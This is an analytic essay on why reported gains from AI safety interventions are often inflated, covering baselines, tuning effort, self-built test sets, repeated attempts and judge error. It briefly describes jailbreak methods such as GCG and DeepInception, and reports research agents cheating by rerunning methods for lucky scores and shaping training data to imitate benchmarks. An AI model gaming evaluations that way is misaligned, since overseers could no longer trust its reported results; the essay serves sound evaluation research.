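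On a slightly different set of six benchmarks, all mathematical, the corrected standard method scored 57.0, while the best published mixed-policy result, from a method called SRFT, was 53.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, the standard method led the best rival by 43.7 to 21.5. That lead is less certain, because three of the five rival scores, including the best one, came from papers that had used a different chat template. SRFT did better on three tests of science and general knowledge, where it averaged 62.5 and the standard method 59.9.

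SRFT's own comparison had a different problem. Its supervised baseline worked correctly but was poorly tuned, with a learning rate one-tenth of that used in the other papers and a batch size twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues repeated that training, the baseline scored 48.3, 7.6 points below SRFT. With the other papers' settings, it scored 53.8, which cut SRFT's lead to 2.1 points.

These corrections undermine the published comparisons more than the methods. Limozin and colleagues note that mixed-policy training might still help if applied after proper supervised fine-tuning, which none of the papers tried. They couldn't confirm the exact baseline set-up in two of the five papers, and they tested only two models. When they reran one rival method, LUFFY, it scored 46.3, well below its published 50.1. A reanalysis can therefore produce a weak comparator too, although this doesn't affect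 the 3.8-point lead, which is calculated from SRFT's published score.

These results all concern mathematics, and the study did not check any safety papers. But safety researchers also use supervised fine-tuning, both as an intervention and as a comparator, and Limozin and colleagues warn that the bugs could affect findings in any area that relies on the same software. Training the comparator with the faulty code would probably raise its failure rate and make a rival intervention look better than it is. If the new intervention was trained with the faulty code instead, its measured gain would be too small.

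A baseline can also be weak because the researchers chose a method that is easy to beat. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three AI coding agents write 117 computer science papers, then examined the papers together with the code and logs. All three agents tended to compare their methods with older ones, even when their papers discussed newer ones as related work. One paper on data cleaning closely resembled an existing study, ShapleyPipe, but didn't cite it or include a comparison with it. In about 24% of the papers, the experiments didn't match the plan. This category includes both baselines that an agent planned but never ran and other missing experiments, so the share of papers with a missing baseline is unknown.

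The agents' instructions had already called for at least two meaningful baselines, one of them strong or recent, with the same computing power and tuning as the new method. They also prohibited intentionally weak baselines. Written guidelines were evidently not enough for these agents, which ran on models from early 2026. The audit doesn't show how often human researchers do the same.

### Giving the comparator less effort

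A correct, up-to-date comparator can still lose because the team has barely tuned it. Researchers usually try many versions of their own intervention and adjust it as scores come in. If they run the comparator once, with settings designed for another model, part of the new intervention's advantage comes from the extra attempts. Tests of attacks have the same problem. Beyer and colleagues point out that papers usually run GCG with its default settings, which use many steps, so it looks slow beside a new attack. GCG can reach substantial success rates with far fewer steps.

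Extra attempts make an intervention look better even if none of them improves it. Suppose that 150 versions each have a true failure rate of 30%, and a team tests each version on its own set of 200 prompts. The best version would appear to fail on only about 22%, while a comparator with the same true rate, tested once, would average 30%. If the team used the same prompts for every version, some of the random error would be common to all of them, so the best one would stand out less.

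Chen and colleagues' comparison of agents with human researchers has both of these differences in effort. They recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a training method. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten kinds. For each idea, the team implemented it, trained the target model three times and scored it with the same evaluation that the agents used. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the headroom than the best human idea, and the agents' search took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake that idea.

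In Chen and colleagues' study, people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents saw every score and shared their results. The agents' reported figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues say they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". They add that taking the maximum of so many noisy scores biases the agents' figure upwards, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas. In the study's opening summary, they report that the human methods did worse but don't mention that people couldn't revise them.

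The scoring rules probably made having only one attempt a particular disadvantage. An idea scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved or reduced general ability too much. On three of the seven kinds of misbehaviour, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Someone who saw such a result might have been able to fix it with a small change, such as gentler training, and the agents had many chances to make such changes.

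It isn't obvious what equal effort would mean here. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour and estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run. The agent figure leaves out the cost of training the target models. For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, while four people (the average) working for eight hours would cost $4,800. The people had the larger budget but made far fewer attempts. A developer deciding how to spend money might reasonably compare the two at equal cost. To find out who has better ideas, the researchers would have to give both the same chance to revise.

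Another of the study's experiments comes closer to this. The team started 30 new agent runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. This result fits the explanation that revision produced much of the agents' lead, but can't confirm it, because agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try.

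### Error, convenience and selective reporting

The teams affected by the DeepSpeed error had no obvious way to notice it. A team that chooses a weaker baseline for convenience knows that it is taking the easier option, such as default settings or one round of human ideas, and often says so. In selective reporting, a team runs several comparisons and publishes those that favour its method. Error, convenience and selective reporting can all produce the same inflated gain, so the size of the gain is not evidence of motive. For example, Limozin and colleagues showed that SRFT's baseline settings were poor, but that doesn't explain why its team used them.

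Missing information doesn't show motive either. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) audited the details that papers gave about their evaluations. Every score of zero was for an omission, and the audit found no false statements. It recommends that evaluation software record these details automatically. Twelve papers is a small sample, and the audit covered benchmarks for AI agents rather than safety interventions.

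The three causes need different checks. Another team can find an error by rerunning the comparator with independent code, as Limozin and colleagues did. A list of how many settings the original team tried for each method would show unequal effort. Selective reporting is harder to detect because checking for it requires a record of the runs that the original team didn't publish. Each agent in Zhang and colleagues' study saved its plan before starting, so they could identify planned baselines that never ran.

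Chen and colleagues had a similar record for their own agents, including the agents' written reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

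## Validation sets that each study builds for itself

An intervention's measured gain also depends on who wrote the test prompts. Many safety teams write their own, and some look for prompts that make the target model fail, which can make the starting failure rate unusually high. If the prompts also resemble the intervention's training data, the failure rate after the intervention can be unusually low.

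*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes the Automated Alignment Agent, a system that builds such sets automatically. Given one example of unsafe behaviour, the system writes prompts that might provoke more of that behaviour, divides them into sets, and fine-tunes the model until the behaviour becomes rare. It came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in March 2026, and the ReSI study later used it for comparison.

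### How A3 builds its prompts

A3 starts from a single prompt that made the target model misbehave. It has a model describe the failure and form a hypothesis about how the prompt caused it. Each hypothesis is a category of prompts, defined by structure or topic, that should trigger the same behaviour. An invented example for sycophancy is conversations in which the user claims to be a doctor and rejects a correct medical answer.

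For each hypothesis, A3 uses Bloom, Anthropic's evaluation framework, to write 20 harmful prompts. It then replaces the harmful part of each prompt to get 20 benign ones, which are used to check whether training has made the model overcautious. "Harmful" is broad enough to include, in the sycophancy experiment, a conversation in which the user wrongly rejects a correct answer. In the benign version, the user is right to object.

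Before proposing another hypothesis, the agent is given all the earlier ones, with sample prompts, the model's failure rate on each and its rate of needless refusals. A new hypothesis differs from an existing one by at most two changes. For each kind of misbehaviour, Zhang, Sleight and Benton ran ten rounds of five or six hypotheses, or about 55 hypotheses and 1,100 harmful prompts.

A3 then puts 70% of this material into a training set, 20% into a validation set and 10% into an "out-of-distribution" set. The training and validation prompts come from the same hypotheses. The out-of-distribution prompts come from other hypotheses, which an agent sets aside because they differ from the rest, for instance by being the most complicated.

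Another agent fine-tunes the target model, which is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in most experiments. It tries 30 combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the weight of each hypothesis and the amount of ordinary training data mixed in to preserve the model's abilities. Before each new attempt, it sees the earlier results. The aim is a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, and as few false positives (overcautious answers to benign prompts) as possible. The team selects the best versions by their validation results, then reports their results on the out-of-distribution set.

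### Prompts sought out because the model fails on them

An agent with a record of which prompts caused failures will tend to write more like them. This helps a developer who wants to find the full extent of a fault. But the starting failure rate then reflects the kinds of requests where the search found failures, which users may rarely make. A high starting rate also leaves more failures for the intervention to remove, so the absolute reduction can be larger than on ordinary requests.

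OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports figures for both kinds of prompt. One of its benchmarks uses difficult conversations built around cases that OpenAI's existing models had not handled well. On the benchmark's harassment prompts, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's answers were unsafe. On conversations broadly representative of real traffic, OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of the model's turns would be marked as potential harassment violations. An intervention that halved both rates would lower the benchmark rate by 8.9 percentage points and the traffic rate by 0.028 points, which is 8,900 and 28 fewer per 100,000 answers, respectively.

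The two rates come from different measurements, so their ratio isn't exact. OpenAI describes the traffic estimate as experimental and warns that the benchmark's error rates don't represent average traffic. Papers that use prompts chosen to elicit failures need the same warning.

Prompts found through one model's failures are also unfair to that model. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm that removes the test questions a chosen "adversary" model finds easy. They repeated this with 18 adversary models on four datasets of language and common-sense questions. Filtering with stronger adversaries generally made the tests harder for every model, but the adversary's own score fell most. Nearly every model ranked lower, usually by several places, when it was the adversary.

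A3's target model is in the adversary's position, because the agent developed the prompts from that model's failures. Zhang, Sleight and Benton also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on the prompts, and report that the treated Qwen model beat other models on these targeted tests. That comparison is biased in both directions. Because the search targeted Qwen's weaknesses, the untreated Qwen looks worse beside the commercial models than it would on neutral prompts. The treated Qwen looks better because it had trained on closely related prompts and the commercial models had not.

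Phang and colleagues also found that filtering with strong models left a larger share of questions whose correct answer people disputed. In a safety test, a disputed prompt may count as a failure even though the model did nothing wrong. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to get worse on OpenAI's hate-speech prompts, but OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

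### Regression to the mean

Another mistake is for a team to keep individual prompts because the model failed on them and then count those failures as the starting score. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an unsafe answer once and a safe one the next time. Some of the selected prompts nearly always fail, but others usually pass and failed only by chance. Most of the prompts that failed by chance pass when the team runs them again, an effect called regression to the mean.

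In a hypothetical study, a team has 1,000 prompts. The untreated model fails with probability 0.8 on each prompt in one half and 0.2 on each prompt in the other. The team runs every prompt once, keeps the ones on which the model failed, and runs those again without changing the model.

| Chance of failure | Prompts | Failed once and kept | Failed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 320 |
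| 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 340 |

The prompts have a failure rate of 100% on the first run because the team kept only those that failed. On the second run, 340 of the 500 fail, or 68%. If the team had fine-tuned the model between the runs, it would have measured an improvement of 32 percentage points even if the training had done nothing.

In general, if p is a prompt's chance of failure, the kept prompts fail again at a rate of

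mean(p²) / mean(p)

which here is 0.34/0.50. The false gain is the distance from this rate to 100%. It is zero if every prompt either always fails or never does. If every prompt fails half the time, the false gain is 50 points. Keeping only prompts that failed twice in a row reduces it in this example from 32 points to 24, because fewer prompts get through by luck.

The remedy is to measure the starting score again, on new answers, after choosing the prompts. The untreated model then starts at a 68% failure rate, a useless intervention also ends at 68%, and the gain is zero. An intervention that halved every prompt's chance of failure would end at 34%. The team would report a gain of 34 points with the new starting score and 66 points without it. The new measurement removes the false gain, but the selected prompts are still harder than the original 1,000, on which the same intervention would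 lower the failure rate from 50% to 25%.

With the randomness switched off, the untreated model would give the same answers on both runs, and its starting score would stay at 100%. The problem would remain, though, because almost any change to the model, including harmless training on unrelated data, could turn some borderline failures into successes. To measure that effect, the team could train a second copy of the model on unrelated data and test it on the same prompts, or write new prompts of the same kind.

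*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a well-known test of expert knowledge, tried to filter out questions that existing models could answer, but models still scored above zero on the finished test. The paper attributes this to noise, since a model can guess wrong on a question once and right later, so those points would not count as an improvement in the models.

As Zhang, Sleight and Benton describe it, A3's procedure does not discard the prompts a model passed, so it should avoid this error. Its prompts may be harder than ordinary ones, but the failures on them are real. ReSI does select on failure, because it trains on attacks that succeeded against the current model. Zheng and colleagues avoid the false gain by measuring improvement on different prompts, drawn from the original pool whether or not the model had failed on them.

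### Validation prompts that resemble the training data

A bigger concern with A3 is its final score. Its validation prompts come from the same hypotheses as its training prompts, and the same software generated both. A model can do well on the validation prompts by learning to recognise the type of conversation, without becoming less sycophantic in general.

Anthropic found something similar when it trained a model on ethical dilemmas resembling its own test for agentic misalignment (harmful behaviour by a model working as an agent). The model's misalignment rate on that test fell, but it did no better on separate automated audits. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

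A3's out-of-distribution set partly addresses this. Its hypotheses don't appear in the training data, so a model that had only memorised the training categories should fail on it. But the prompts come from the same generator, each hypothesis is within two changes of another one, and the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scores the answers. The set is also small. If it holds a tenth of the harmful prompts, it has about 110, drawn from five or six hypotheses.

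For sycophancy, the treated model failed on 5.3% of the out-of-distribution set, or about six prompts, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. Zhang, Sleight and Benton then ran the model on an external sycophancy benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, where the failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0% (the match with the 68% in the example above is a coincidence). The published margins of 2.3 and 2.5 points match standard errors on about 400 prompts. If that is what they are, the fall is 26 points, give or take 7.

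The external result is good evidence that A3's training works beyond its own prompts. It also shows that 5.3% is not the treated model's general rate of sycophancy, since the model failed eight times as often on another reasonable test.

The relative reduction is 38% on the external benchmark. It must be larger on A3's own set if the untreated model failed there more than 8.6% of the time. The untreated model almost certainly did, since a lighter version of A3, which only adds 20 examples to the prompt, still failed on 35% of the set.

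The similarity between A3's training and test prompts may explain only part of the difference between 5.3% and 42.0%, because the two tests also contain different conversations and score them by different rules. A3's prompts mostly have a user pushing back against a correct answer, and its judge is given the expected response. The external benchmark may include forms of sycophancy that are harder to remove with any training, or use stricter scoring. To separate these explanations, someone would have to write new prompts from a plain description of the failure, without seeing A3's, and score the models' answers to all the prompts by the same rule.

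The results of the two tests point in the same direction. Zhang, Sleight and Benton also fine-tuned the Qwen model on Wei and colleagues' existing sycophancy training data. That model did worse on A3's validation and out-of-distribution prompts, and it also got worse on the external benchmark. The external result supports their conclusion that A3's data is more comprehensive, but they used the settings that suited A3's data, so the model trained on Wei and colleagues' data may have had less tuning.

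Self-built prompts can also bias a comparison between two interventions. For "nesting jailbreaks", which combine several simple jailbreaks in one prompt, the team built a rival that generated ten times as many training prompts as it needed and kept the 10% that drew the worst answers. The rival failed on 19% of A3's validation prompts and 12.7% of the out-of-distribution prompts. The validation figure is unfair to the rival because A3 had trained on the hypotheses behind those prompts and the rival had not. The out-of-distribution figure is fairer, and still well above the 5% target. The rival's lower failure rate on the out-of-distribution prompts also suggests that hypotheses chosen for being different weren't necessarily harder.

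Zhang, Sleight and Benton deserve credit for publishing the external scores next to their own, since A3 would have looked far more effective without them. They also report a disappointing result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the sycophancy failure rate fell by little more than 2%. A3 had to use 85% of that model's training budget on ordinary data to preserve its general abilities.

### Choosing a version and reporting its score on the same prompts

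A validation set can mislead even if its prompts are fair and weren't selected on failure. When a study picks the best of many versions, part of that version's low failure rate is due to luck, as in the earlier example with 150 versions. This makes f₁ too low, which exaggerates the gain further if the study also inflated f₀ by selecting prompts on failure.

A3 tries 30 versions. If its validation set has about 220 harmful prompts and every version has a true failure rate of 10%, the version that scores best would seem to fail on about 6%, or a little more because every version is tested on the same prompts.

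Usually the versions differ in quality as well as luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula for the share of the winner's measured lead over the average version that is real:

s² / (s² + e²)

Here, s is the spread in the versions' true quality and e is the size of the independent error in their scores. If both are two points, half the lead is real. More prompts make e smaller, so a larger share of the lead is real.

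Hu and Tang tested this on systems in which a Qwen model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the system adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. Every round used the same selection items, which served as a validation set. With 16 selection items, the final score on them exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In runs where the researchers also checked every proposal on 600 held-out items, most rewrites after the first round made the system worse.

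The tasks were classification and school mathematics, and the selection sets were often smaller than a typical safety test, so these figures don't transfer directly. But the bias comes from picking the highest score, whatever the scores measure. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes it across whole leaderboards. Among models of equal true performance, those near the top tend to have inflated scores and those near the bottom deflated ones.

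A held-out set avoids the bias if the team scores both the original model and the chosen version on it. Hu and Tang found that 64 held-out items removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. Sixty-four items might be enough to confirm study A's 40-point gain, but not to choose between two interventions a few points apart.

A3 follows this practice by using the validation set to decide which versions count as best and the out-of-distribution set for the reported result. Several versions can count as best at once, when one has fewer failures and another has fewer false positives. If a team then chose among them by their out-of-distribution scores, the bias would return, because the team would be choosing and reporting on the same prompts.

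In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose SIREN, a more elaborate method for reporting results after a search, with confidence intervals that account for the search's selection of versions. Once the search ends, the team freezes a shortlist of versions and takes a pool of test items that the search never used. SIREN splits the pool at random many times, uses one part of each split to weight the versions by their scores and the other part to measure the weighted shortlist's performance, then averages over the splits. In experiments on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned version beat the default. SIREN estimates the performance of the weighted shortlist, which can differ from that of the one version a developer releases.

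### When a self-built set is justified

Sometimes a team has to build its own validation set. Zhang, Sleight and Benton report external benchmarks for sycophancy and political neutrality but not for nesting jailbreaks, so their only evidence that A3 reduces nesting jailbreaks comes from prompts that A3 generated. A team may also need its own set to test for a specific fault. If a developer finds that a model gives in to users who claim to be doctors, a general sycophancy benchmark may contain hardly any prompts that test whether training fixed this.

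Public tests also have weaknesses. Models may have seen the prompts in training, and developers may tune for them. *SOTA or Luck?* notes that some researchers have built private test suites because they worry about vendors doing this. Automated researchers also tune for tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another account of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, lists designing training data to imitate the benchmark as one of the ways the agents cheated. New prompts at least can't have been in the target model's original training data.

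Old tests also become too easy. OpenAI introduced its difficult conversations because models were doing so well on its earlier tests that further progress was hard to measure. For a similar reason, it replaced an older jailbreak benchmark with multi-turn attacks based on the work of red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave).

These are good reasons to build a set for finding a fault and checking that a fix works on one model, but they don't make the measured gain comparable with one from another team's set. A team that wants its result to apply beyond its own set can, with fairly little extra work, write a last batch of prompts after finalizing the fix, preferably using a different generator or author, and run the model on them with and without the fix. It can also keep a random sample of ordinary prompts, chosen without regard to failure, to estimate how common the fault is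 outside the prompts found by searching for failures.

An external benchmark takes little extra work and tests whether the fix works beyond the failure as the team defined it. A good result is strong evidence that it does, unless the benchmark has leaked into the training data. A poor result is hard to interpret, as the two sycophancy scores show.

If prompts have to come from failures, they should come from the failures of several models. Phang and colleagues suggest this to spread the disadvantage across models, and they advise against using the adversary model to measure how hard a test is. They expect using several models to cost much more, and it wouldn't remove the excess of disputed questions, which appeared with every adversary they tried. In a safety study, the target model also wouldn't fail on some of the prompts even before the intervention, so the starting failure rate would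 be lower and the reported gain would probably be smaller.

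## Judges, attempts and formats that change what a failure rate means

Two teams can give the same prompts to the same model and still report different failure rates if they allow different numbers of attempts per prompt, use different judges or ask for answers in different formats. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make attack success rates comparable. The first is "conceptual coherence", meaning that the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing. The second is "measurement validity", meaning that each rate accurately estimates its quantity. Better measurement can't fix a lack of coherence. Even when two rates are meant to estimate the same quantity, a poor judge or poor prompts can make either one invalid.

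A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation and reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG, but the two rates measure different things. The team generated one answer per request for GCG. For its own attack, it generated 392 answers per request across 49 sampling settings, used a scoring model to pick the one that looked most harmful, and judged only that answer. The 89% is therefore close to the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 392 attempts, while the 31% is the share that drew one in a single attempt.

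When Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under almost every sampling setting. The settings made a large difference only when each request was tried many times. They also gave a smaller Llama 2 model the unmodified requests from a study of 17 jailbreaks, 50 times each, with the randomness set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

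The same jailbreak study also has a validity problem, because some of its 160 supposedly harmful requests are not clearly harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A team that tested an intervention on such requests could train the model to refuse them and record the over-refusal as a safety gain.

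### How the number of attempts changes a gain

Suppose that a model has the same chance p of failing each time it answers a prompt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one failure in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

because (1 − p)^K is the chance that every answer is safe. With p = 0.01, the result is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90, although the model is the same.

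Suppose an intervention cuts the chance of failure per attempt from 5% to 1% on every prompt. The reported gain then depends on how many attempts a study allows before it counts a prompt as safe.

| Attempts per prompt | Starting rate | Final rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 4 points | 80% | 5.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 46 points | 72% | 8.0 |
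| 100 | 99% | 63% | 36 points | 36% | 97 |

For the same intervention on the same model, the 20-attempt study reports a percentage-point reduction more than eleven times as large as the single-attempt study's, but a smaller relative reduction. The absolute reduction peaks at about 54 points near 40 attempts, then shrinks to less than one point at 500, because with enough attempts both versions of the model fail on almost every prompt.

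Mixing the two attempt counts is worse. If the baseline is the 64% from the 20-attempt study and the treated model is run only once per prompt, an intervention with no effect would appear to lower the failure rate by 59 percentage points.

Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the formula can't convert a published single-attempt rate into a 20-attempt rate. An intervention can even lower the first rate and raise the second. Suppose an untreated model always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, while the treated model has a 2% chance of failing on any prompt. With one attempt, the failure rate falls from 10% to 2%. With 20 attempts, it rises from 10% to 33%. The single-attempt result is the better guide to what happens when ordinary users ask once, and the 20-attempt result to what a persistent attacker can get.

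A study that runs each prompt several times also has to specify what it counts. The VibeThinker-3B experiment reported the share of all answers that were unsafe, so the original model's 15.44% is a single-attempt rate. If the researchers had counted prompts with at least one unsafe answer in eight attempts, a model with that rate could have scored anywhere from about 15% to 100%.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much repeated attempts can raise a baseline failure rate. They gave Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, all three judges found a failure rate of 0%. With 100 answers per request, at a common default level of randomness, one of the judges found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests. An informal manual check found about 42%. A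 team that tried each request once would have concluded that the model had no failures for an intervention to reduce.

The number of attempts also affects which attack looks most dangerous, and so which one a team may use to test an intervention. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers each. DeepInception, which uses a fictional scenario, succeeded on 32% with one answer each. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks at most five answers per request, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. They also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

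Studies that use the same attack can judge different numbers of answers. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps and counted a success at any step. Nguyen and colleagues also ran it for 250 steps but judged only the answer to the final string.

### Three judges for the same attacks

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks with the same 50 requests on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They scored the results with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second is a classifier trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The third is a model judge, Qwen3-30B, which follows written instructions from StrongREJECT, an existing evaluation method. It classifies each answer as a refusal or not, and rates how specific and convincing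 the non-refusals are.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Low-resource language attacks translate a request into a language that is rare in training data. They ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the model judge. Of the 50 Vicuna answers to these attacks that the researchers examined, 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these answers as successful attacks because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they give the attacker nothing useful.

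Suppose a developer trained the models to answer every attack in this set with a standard refusal. The absolute reduction would be 96 points by keyword matching and 2.7 points by the model judge. Most of the 96-point reduction would come from replacing useless answers with refusals.

The model judge found far more successes than the classifier for DeepInception and persuasive prompts, so it is not simply stricter. Its accuracy is also unproven, because there were no independent labels to check it against, and the Qwen model that acted as judge also wrote the persuasive prompts, the attack it scored highest. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once and make no claim of statistical significance. A difference of 93 points on 150 cases is too large to be chance, but smaller differences in their results could be.

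### When a judge's errors cancel out

Researchers often assume that an imperfect judge does little harm to a gain, because it makes the same mistakes before and after the intervention. This is only partly true. Write TPR (true positive rate) for the share of unsafe answers that the judge marks as unsafe, and FPR (false positive rate) for the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as unsafe. If the true failure rate is f, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the judge will on average report

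TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f)

If both error rates stay the same when the intervention changes f₀ to f₁, subtracting the two reported rates gives

(TPR − FPR) × (f₀ − f₁)

A useless intervention then correctly shows no gain. But a real gain looks smaller than it is, and the relative reduction can shrink much more for one study than for another. Suppose the original rates in studies A and B were true, and the same judge scored both, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. Study A's failure rate would appear to fall from 58% to 26%, and study B's from 22% to 13%. The relative reductions would be 55% and 40%, instead of the true 67% and 73%. Study B's reduction would look smaller than study A's because most of the failures recorded for B's treated model would be false alarms.

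If a judge's error rates change with the intervention, even an intervention with no effect can appear to reduce failures. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of unsafe answers and 16% of safe ones on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. If the two systems were the treated and untreated versions of one model, the intervention would appear to prevent 14 failures per 100 prompts when it actually prevented none. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both versions.

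Safety interventions are likely to change a judge's error rates because they often change how a model writes. A treated model may apologise more, add warnings, explain its refusals or give longer answers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of a model's output could raise a judge's false negative rate, the share of unsafe answers it misses, by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. If study A's intervention changed only the model's style, and this raised the judge's false negative rate by 24 points, the measured failure rate would fall by about 14 points.

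*Style Over Substance* (2026) isolates the effect by adding fixed, readable sentences around otherwise unchanged answers. Some of the judges' verdicts flipped, and each flip had to be an error because the content was the same. The study couldn't confirm that the added sentences reorder models on a leaderboard, because the rankings already shifted with a different judge or another sample.

Keyword judges are especially sensitive to style. They may record a new failure when training replaces a model's stock apology with a reasoned refusal, or a success for the intervention when the treated model apologises and then complies. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested models inside agent scaffolds, which are programs that add tools or divide a task among several model calls. Rescoring the answers with a keyword-based refusal classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four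 of five exploratory findings, because the classifier misclassified wordy refusals as partial compliance.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,642 human labels, for answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. One automated judge had already flagged all of these answers as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also reports that the most harmless rating was the most common, which fits the counts.) Four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic of the request.

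These judges would do better in an ordinary test than the coin-flip result implies, because the selection left out plain refusals, which any judge can recognise. The variation between models matters more for measuring a gain, because a treated model may differ from the untreated one in the same ways as two separate models.

False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would wrongly record at least one success for 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, if its errors are independent. A perfectly safe model would then appear to fail on about 40% of requests.

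A team can correct for judge error by having people label a sample of answers from both versions of the model, including answers that the judge passed as safe. It can then estimate TPR and FPR separately for each version and solve for the true rate:

f = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The method needs many labels when failures are rare, and it becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back missed failures. Precision also falls when an intervention works, because fewer answers are harmful. With the 90% and 10% judge above, it would drop from 93% to 69% in study A, so a team can't estimate it on the untreated model and apply it to both models.

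### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

Gringras also tested whether the form of a question changes a model's safety score. Five models answered 220 questions, each with and without answer options. Half of the 4,400 answers came from a single call to the model, and half from a scaffold that asked three times and combined the answers. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers, with differences calculated before rounding.

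| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Factual questions about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

An earlier forum report on the same research, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, made stronger claims. It reported a BBQ difference of 16.2 points, based on a multiple-choice score of 83.0%, and said a separately pre-registered experiment had validated the effect of format. The October 2026 revision of the paper puts the multiple-choice score at 94.3% and calls the format experiment exploratory. Gringras froze that experiment's design before collecting data but did not pre-register it. The sycophancy and TruthfulQA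 figures are the same in both.

The scoring changed along with the format, so the remaining differences don't show that models behave more safely without answer options. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers and compared them with a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The forum report argues that a lenient judge would also have raised scores on the two non-safety tests, but those didn't rise. That counts against general leniency, but the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark and could still have been lenient on sycophancy. Gringras therefore treats each difference as a property of the whole procedure.

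When comparing gains, the size of the difference between formats matters more than its cause. In multiple-choice form, Claude Opus 4.6 gave sycophantic answers 57.9% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 42.9% of the time. In open-ended form, the rates were 25.0% and 40.0%, which reversed the models' ranking. An intervention on Opus could therefore reduce its rate by at most 57.9 percentage points in multiple-choice form and 25.0 in open-ended form. These rates come from 70 questions, and the gap could differ by several points on another set.

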